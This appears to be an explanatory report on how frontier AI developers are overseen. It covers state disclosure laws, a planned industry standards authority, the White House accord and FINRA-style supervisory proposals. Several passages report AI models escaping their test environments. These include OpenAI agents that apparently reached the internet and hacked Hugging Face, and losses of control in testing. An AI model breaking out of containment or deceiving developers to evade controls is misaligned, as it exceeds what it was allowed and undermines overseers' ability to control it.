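# Self-regulatory and co-regulatory bodies for overseeing frontier AI developers

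## Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers usually define the group by how much computing power went into a model, or by the company's revenue or spending. Governments can oversee these companies with their own staff, or they can leave part of the work to private bodies, such as trade associations, auditing firms or membership organizations that can fine their members. Proposals of both kinds exist for AI, most of them from 2026. They differ more on who should do which part of the oversight than on whether developers need it.

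Much of the work concerns disclosure, which is what a developer publishes or reports about its models' risks, safeguards and incidents. A *safety framework* is a developer's standing plan for dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might promise to test how well each new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards before releasing any model that exceeds a stated threshold. A *model report*, which developers often call a system card or model card, comes out with a release and covers one model. It might show that the model broke into a mock company network in a test run by an outside group. An *incident report* covers something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and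 hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

In each of these documents the company describes itself, as an issuer does in securities markets. An issuer is a firm that sells shares or bonds to the public, and securities law requires it to publish facts about its business that investors could hardly find out alone. A frontier developer publishing a model report is like an issuer in the sense that matters here, even though it isn't selling securities, because it knows far more about the product than its readers do and gains if they are reassured. A related term, issuer-pays, covers any arrangement in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge, as bond sellers do with the agencies that rate their bonds.

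### Five functions and who performs them

Oversight involves at least five jobs: writing the rules, checking whether companies follow them, punishing breaches, hearing appeals when a company disputes a finding, and paying for it all. Checking requires access to company records and the expertise to understand them. The source of funding matters because an inspector whose income depends on the company under inspection has a reason to go easy on it.

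A government can hand the writing, checking or enforcing of rules to a private body and keep the rest. In strict self-regulation, an industry writes and applies its own rules without a public authority approving them. In supervised self-regulation, a private self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes and enforces rules for its members, but a government agency, the supervisor, approves the rules, hears appeals and can act in the SRO's place. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. In co-regulation, public and private bodies share the work under a law that sets each one's role, which is roughly how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works. In licensed verification, private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) hold a government license to assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The proposed FRONTIER Act takes this approach.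 In direct regulation, a public agency does the work itself.

| Arrangement | Writes the rules | Checks compliance | Punishes breaches | Hears appeals | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry, or each company for itself | The industry body, or nobody | The industry body, usually at most by expulsion | The industry body, if anyone | Member companies |
| Supervised self-regulation | An SRO, with the supervisor's approval | The SRO; the supervisor inspects the SRO | The SRO; the supervisor can step in | The supervisor, then the courts | Member companies, through fees |
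| Co-regulation | Public and private bodies together | Either, as the law provides | Usually a public agency | Usually the courts | Both, in shares that vary |
| Licensed verification | Government sets the goals; IVOs may fill in the detail | An IVO | The IVO withholds its approval; government penalizes developers and revokes IVO licenses | An agency or the courts | Usually the developer (issuer-pays) |
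| Direct regulation | A public agency | The agency's own staff | The agency or a court | The courts | Taxpayers, or a levy on companies |

Real systems combine features from different rows, and many writers count a supervised SRO as a form of co-regulation. The labels matter less than who fills each cell. Any overseer, public or private, may come to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public, which political scientists call capture. The usual remedy for a private body is a public backstop, meaning a government with the power and readiness to step in when that body fails to act.

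### Self-regulation by order of the state

Enforced self-regulation, in which a government orders companies to regulate themselves and holds them to it, owes most to Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, who described it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The state requires each company to write its own rules for the hazard in question. A public agency reviews the draft, takes comments from outside groups, and approves it or sends it back. If a company offers nothing acceptable, it gets the state's standard rules instead. Once the agency has approved a company's rules, violating them is illegal. The company also sets up an internal compliance group, whose head must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group. Government inspectors spend most of their time checking that this group does its job.

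Ayres and Braithwaite thought that rules a company writes for itself would fit it better than general ones, change faster as technology changed, and win more commitment from the managers who wrote them. They conceded that the agency would have to read a separate rulebook for every company, that companies would try to write rules that suit themselves, and that compliance staff's careers depend on the people they monitor. The number of rulebooks is hardly a problem in frontier AI because there are few developers, but it is harder to find officials who can tell a good rulebook from a bad one.

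Their scheme also depends on a pyramid of enforcement measures. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company doesn't cooperate, moves up through warnings and fines to, at the extreme, revoking its license to operate. Companies cooperate at the persuasion stage because the regulator can impose the harsher penalties, and without those penalties enforced self-regulation reverts to ordinary self-regulation.

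### What three states already require

Three US states have gone part of the way. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened a working group that reported in June 2025, and SB 53 followed. California State Assembly staff called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. It became law on September 29, 2025 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation) and took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on March 27, 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Illinois came third, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker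 Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

The figures below come from AGORA's copy of the California statute, the amending bill on the New York State Senate site, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York start date also appears in the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

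| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours, on the same test |
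| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

Illinois's law takes effect in stages. It starts at the beginning of 2027, but the duty to publish a framework and the audit requirement begin a year later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press account from November 2026, omits this delay and gives the start of 2027 for the whole law.

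The duties in these laws are nearly identical. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework covering ten listed topics, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the model report, and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model helps someone make a biological weapon. The civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules apply only to large developers, so these laws set no fine for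 a smaller company with a model above the computing threshold that fails to report an incident.

The threshold for mandatory incident reporting is high. Developers must report theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. News reports of the Hugging Face attack mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so any duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause, and lawyers could dispute at length whether that clause applies.

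California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, shows how much can fall below the threshold. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Press accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older and broader grounds than SB 53.

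Even the reports that developers must file are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, which promise anonymized annual summaries instead. The first summaries are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also report incidents to California through a portal linked from *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the site of the state's emergency office, Cal OES. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report violations, but New York's RAISE Act has no such clause.

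### The functions these laws leave open

The states differ most in how they check developers. California's emergency office reviews incident reports, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to check whether a developer follows its framework. An earlier draft required audits to check this from 2030. California State Assembly staff said the delay would give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, but the final law dropped the requirement.

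New York has set up an office called DIGIT inside its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier AI developers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time hire in September 2026, with more to follow and department staff already at work. The Paypers reported that a new center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review frameworks. The staff is small for overseeing companies of this size, but the law has not yet taken effect, so it is early to judge the office.

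Illinois has a private auditor check developers' compliance. The developer hires and pays the auditor each year, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor does not assess whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives would go further, with licensed IVOs auditing developers twice a year.

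Each state's attorney general remains responsible for punishment and must go to court to collect penalties for breaches of the disclosure rules. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The penalties are modest, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large". The statutes cap the penalty for each violation, not total liability as Zweifel-Keegan describes, so repeated breaches add up. These laws do not let any state official block a model for poor safeguards, so they lack the top level of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

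Appeals get little attention, which matters little for now because a judge decides any serious penalty. The New York and Illinois agencies can charge $1,000 a day for failure to register, after a hearing. Illinois provides no way to contest an auditor's findings, a gap that would matter much more if a private body could impose fines. New York and Illinois charge large developers proportional shares of the cost of administering the law, while SB 53 sets no such fee.

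The widest gap is in writing the rules. All three legislatures listed the topics a framework must cover and left the content to the developer. As in enforced self-regulation, the company writes the rules and the state can penalize a large developer that breaks them. But the states left out the agency that reviews the draft and can reject it. New York's office may issue regulations and consider further reporting and publication requirements, but the act does not require it to approve frameworks. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise less, because that leaves them less to breach. The laws do require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but they name no body to determine what that consensus is.

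## Industry standards without a government supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body that could decide the industry's best practices, with no government agency supervising it. Separately, six companies have signed a safety pledge at the White House. Both efforts are voluntary, and no law penalizes companies for leaving.

### The case for voluntary standards

Speed is the best argument for industry standards without a government supervisor. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, while the companies that signed the White House pledge on September 29, 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, a year earlier. A pledge also doesn't depend on state laws, which may not survive. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block state regulation of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders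 cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

Companies can also revise their own standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until resigning, told reporters that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Robinson was arguing against letting the labs police themselves, but lawmakers also struggle to keep up with releases that frequent. California's governor signed SB 53 about a year after vetoing SB 1047.

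Developers also know things that outsiders don't. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A developer can track perplexity while a model is still in training, before anyone outside the company has used it. The state laws rely instead on computing power, which is easier to count but a weaker indicator of what a model can do. Britain's government testers see a similar need for the companies' help. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.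 It aims to contribute to an industry-wide effort whose results could later inform formal standards, rather than to mandate requirements.

For most of 2026 there was no federal alternative to industry standards, but that may be changing. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported on November 30 that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government halt development of a model that is too powerful to contain easily. Anthropic signed the pledge, but Amodei evidently doesn't think it is enough.

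Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back without being ordered to. It also shows why companies want common standards, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

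### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for a common body dates to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one patterned on FINRA. It would test frontier models before release, with industry funding and US government backing, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis has since given up running Google's AI efforts and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

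By September the companies were working on a version without the government. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of December 6, neither the companies nor any major news outlet had reported a launch, although some news aggregators have described the body as already launched.

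*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, lists the authority's planned tasks. The authority would support testing by outside groups before a model's release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group had discussed several prominent people for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

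Much of the design was still open in September:

- **Testing.** The group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for the work ahead. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide it.
- **Membership.** The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group did not expect Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, to be in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Three companies would thus found the body that decides which of their competitors to examine. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has already accused the leading labs of forming a "cartel".
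- **Enforcement.** The companies have not set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, noted.

The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but politics in Washington prevented it. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. According to Stan, the order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 added that it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

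Without a government supervisor, the Standards Authority would have much less power than FINRA. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. An AI developer that left or was expelled from the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. It would lose some of its reputation and perhaps some cautious customers, but the size of these losses is hard to guess.

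The industry already has a weaker body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It publishes guidance on safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not license models or fine members. The planners want the new authority to be better able than the Forum to carry out its standards, and perhaps to take part in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was skeptical and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organization to answer public worry.

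### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of September 29, 2026 is officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the 308-word document, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two of the signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had opposed new federal rules. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

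The accord describes four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine noted that its emphasis on hacking followed reports from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The table combines the accord's text with the White House statement on the deadlines. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, and CNA (2026) and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reported the statement.

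| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats; keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
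| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports of the teams and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggested that these meetings could matter more than the four layers, which add little to what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The meetings might let competitors coordinate on safety, if antitrust law allows it.

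Two of the six companies have described concrete steps toward outside scrutiny. OpenAI told the Associated Press in October that it was completing contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to updated internal standards and changes to its board, and Google pointed to its existing testing. Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, did not respond.

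### Enforcing a promise as deception

The accord sets no penalties, but a company that breaks a public promise may still break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026). A statement is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

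If a developer advertises that an outside auditor checks its safeguards but never hired one, and customers choose its model partly for that reason, the FTC could bring a case over the false statement. It would not need a special AI law or evidence that the model had hurt anyone. The law firm Kelley Drye made this argument about President Biden's voluntary AI commitments in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023).

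The approach suits the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who has said the agency should apply existing law to AI instead of writing comprehensive new rules. Inside Privacy's *FTC challenges deceptive artificial intelligence claims* gives the example of Workado, which settled allegations that it made misleading claims about its AI product's performance. The FTC has also subpoenaed two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

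The accord's wording is an obstacle to any FTC case based on it. The signatories "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place, and a former federal official who negotiated binding agreements with companies objected in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can prove such statements false. This objection is slightly too harsh, because the accord also includes the statement, about the controls and audits, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise. The December deadlines would help a case more, since the FTC could check whether a company had an auditor by December 31. But the White House published those deadlines, so a company could argue that it never made the promise to consumers. The FTC would have a stronger case if it relied on a company's own website or sales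 material.

Even if the FTC won, the company would usually pay little. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Most cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to stop the deception and report on its compliance. The FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation only if the company then breaks the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of winning refunds for customers. A consent order is still useful because it often lasts 20 years and can require outside assessments, but it comes only after the company has broken its promise.

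Chairman Ferguson would also have to want to bring the case. He is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, and he might not be eager to announce that the accord had failed. State attorneys general are less constrained. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer-protection laws, and many such state laws allow fines for a first offense.

### Objections and a partial defense

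President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and critics have complained that it is nothing more. It names no enforcer, and the White House did not answer directly when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies. Stan observed that the December meeting also set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor had signed a contract but not yet examined any models.

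Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord sets no common testing method or auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company picks its own. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not mention publishing the reports or sending them to the government.

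The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord a partial defense. It likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government license, which it thinks avoids the usual problems of licensing. An audit of a company's procedures can find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the FTC can enforce the arrangement well enough to punish bad actors.

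The point about courts is good, provided the auditors keep detailed records. The point about enforcement seems overstated, given what the FTC can do about a first offense. Cato also says the auditor's scrutiny would assure the public that the labs adhere to the highest standards of care, but an unpublished report can't give the public much assurance.

Unlike most critics, Cato worries that the government has too much discretion. The accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. The federal government has much harsher tools than the FTC, including export controls, which Cato says it used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An administration could use such tools against a company it disliked and cite the accord as a reason, and the company would have no agreed standard to cite in its defense.

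The accord also would not bind a frontier developer founded next year, which would have had no say in its standards. Cato suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord's practices as the industry's standard of care, which would make companies that ignored them easier to sue after an accident. That would extend the standards to companies that never signed, but only after someone had been harmed and a court had ruled.

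## A self-regulatory body under a federal supervisor

Congress could require every frontier developer to join a standards body supervised by a government agency, which the White House accord cannot do. American brokerage firms have worked under such an arrangement since the 1930s. Several proposals from 2026 would adapt it for AI, and most take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their starting point.

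### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

FINRA is a private nonprofit with more than 3,000 member firms. Brokers must belong to it to trade securities, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to his *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

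Rule 4111, which covers firms with a long record of misconduct, shows how a FINRA rule becomes binding. FINRA published a draft for comment in May 2019 and filed a revised version with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC took comments itself before approving the rule in July 2021. Federal law requires members to obey FINRA's rules, so from January 1, 2022 FINRA could label such a firm "restricted" and make it deposit money in an account it can't draw on freely.

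The whole process took 32 months. Thomas estimates that fully revising a rule takes a few months, which may be typical but is optimistic for a contested rule. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

A disciplinary case usually begins when FINRA's examiners inspect a firm's records or a customer complains. If the firm disputes the findings, FINRA's enforcement staff bring charges before a hearing panel. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

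In 2019 FINRA charged Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, with offenses that included imposing a $5,000 monthly fee on customers' accounts. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to pay about $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating a cease-and-desist order and tried to expel it through a faster procedure, and Alpine asked a federal court to intervene. Alpine was still in business in November 2024, more than five years after the charges, when the appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably couldn't use the faster procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

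### The power to order a new standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the electric grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Congress made such standards mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter. In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

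But FERC can only approve a standard or send it back, and Thomas notes that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC, by contrast, can add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. An AI supervisor would need both agencies' powers, because an industry body's most likely failure is never writing the rules its members would find inconvenient.

### Four plans for an AI version

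The best argument for compulsory membership is that it would bind every frontier developer to the same rules, so a company that spent three more weeks on testing wouldn't lose customers to one that skipped it. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A statute could also exempt members' cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

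Developers gained a second reason to want such a body in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook, according to TechCentral. With a standing body and a published test, companies would at least know what they had to pass.

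Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that same month. Demis Hassabis followed on July 14 with a personal essay. Days later, Bloomberg reported on a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, and Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas's second article, published on July 30, is the most detailed of the four.

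| | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Bessent plan | Thomas (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Federal government; agency not named | SEC | New agency inside Commerce |
| Members | Developers of frontier models, defined first by computing power and later by capability | Labs whose models pass thresholds on the body's benchmarks | Not reported | Developers with a model trained on 10^26 or more operations, until a capability test replaces the number |
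| Board | Independent directors and industry | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported | Independent majority of two or three seats |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | Levy on computing providers |
| Before release | Developer attests that it followed its own framework | Voluntary review, later a compulsory test | Unclear | Compulsory tests |

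Google's version would require the least of developers in its first years. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check once a year whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to the FARO confidentially. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the audits "voluntary" when announcing the paper (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Audits against common technical standards would begin once those standards existed.

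Google also overstates how common the model is. Its list of precedents includes the American Medical Association, a voluntary association that does not license doctors and cannot stop them from practicing. FINRA and NERC are much better examples.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raised a different objection, that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would handle national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while existing law, amended in places, would deal with jobs, privacy and children's safety. That seems a reasonable division for a technical body, since expertise in testing for biological weapons doesn't help in judging layoffs. But a FARO's approval would not cover most of the public's worries.

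Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the body to test models itself. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

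In the voluntary stage, labs would hand over their models "up to" 30 days before release, so a lab could comply by doing so only two days before. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise roadmap to making it compulsory. Hassabis gives a condition for that change but no date. He told Axios that labs would see being tested as a mark of prestige, which may well attract a newcomer but would hardly persuade a leading lab to delay a launch.

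The Bessent plan has the fewest published details. It would have created an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, with Wall Street and Silicon Valley helping to set safety standards. Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it, and what role the SEC would play.

### Members, supervisor and board

Thomas's July design would bind every American company with a model above the computing threshold. The supervisor, not the industry body, would update the threshold, because the body's existing members would gain from setting it in their own favor. The supervisor could also designate a company as covered if it had plainly organized itself to avoid the rules.

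Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote. Thomas's reasons for this are partly political and partly practical, since examiners' work on cyber and biological weapons requires security clearances, which foreign nationals cannot get. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of cleared versions of open models, and a company deploying one would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that these rules would not stop a determined individual from running an uncleared model at home, but they would reach businesses, which account for most use.

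The choice of supervisor is harder. Thomas argues that no agency can now offer real independence, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The choice therefore depends on expertise. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator but can't evaluate a model for biological threats. A new agency, which Thomas favored in April, could take years to set up. By July, Thomas preferred to split the Commerce Department's CAISI and build the supervisor from the part that tests models.

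CAISI would be an unreliable supervisor. Its director resigned that same month after about three months in the job, Kahn reported, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A supervisor must be able to overrule companies that pay their engineers far more than it can, and CAISI would need much more money and more stable leadership to do that.

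Because the president controls the supervisor, the body's independence has to come from its board. Thomas's April version gave each member company a board seat. The July version has fewer industry seats and has the members elect who fills them, which makes it harder for one company to push a rule that hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

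A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for independent governor. Each would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto anyone they approved. This procedure would probably produce what Thomas wants, independent governors whom the industry respects. But it also lets the industry governors block anyone they consider hostile, and the supervisor can't use its veto to put that person on the board. The board would likely have a majority that has no financial ties to the labs but isn't eager to confront them.

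In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry about a slower version of the same problem, which they call "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change over time and the board's attention shifts with them. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since regulators in Brussels or Tokyo won't readily defer to an American body that the industry pays for. Reserving seats for public-interest groups would also help with the industry's veto, provided the groups chose their own representatives.

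### Rules, enforcement and money

Without outside pressure, an industry body's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Thomas proposes combining the SEC's power with FERC's, so that the supervisor could ask for a rule on a specified topic by a statutory deadline and put its own rule into force if the body's answer was late or inadequate. Companies that expect the government to act will usually prefer to draft the rules themselves.

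The same power could let a politicized supervisor take over the drafting. Thomas would therefore limit the supervisor's edits to the subjects listed in the statute, require public comment and a reasoned explanation, and let the courts settle disputes.

How quickly the body could update its tests depends on which changes count as minor. In April, Thomas suggested that new benchmarks and adjustments to testing methods could take effect at once, as FINRA's small changes do, and that the agency could suspend them afterward. This would keep the tests current. But a harder benchmark could decide whether a company may sell a product that cost billions of dollars to develop, and the company would dispute that such a change is minor. Rule 4111 shows how long a change can take when it needs the agency's approval first.

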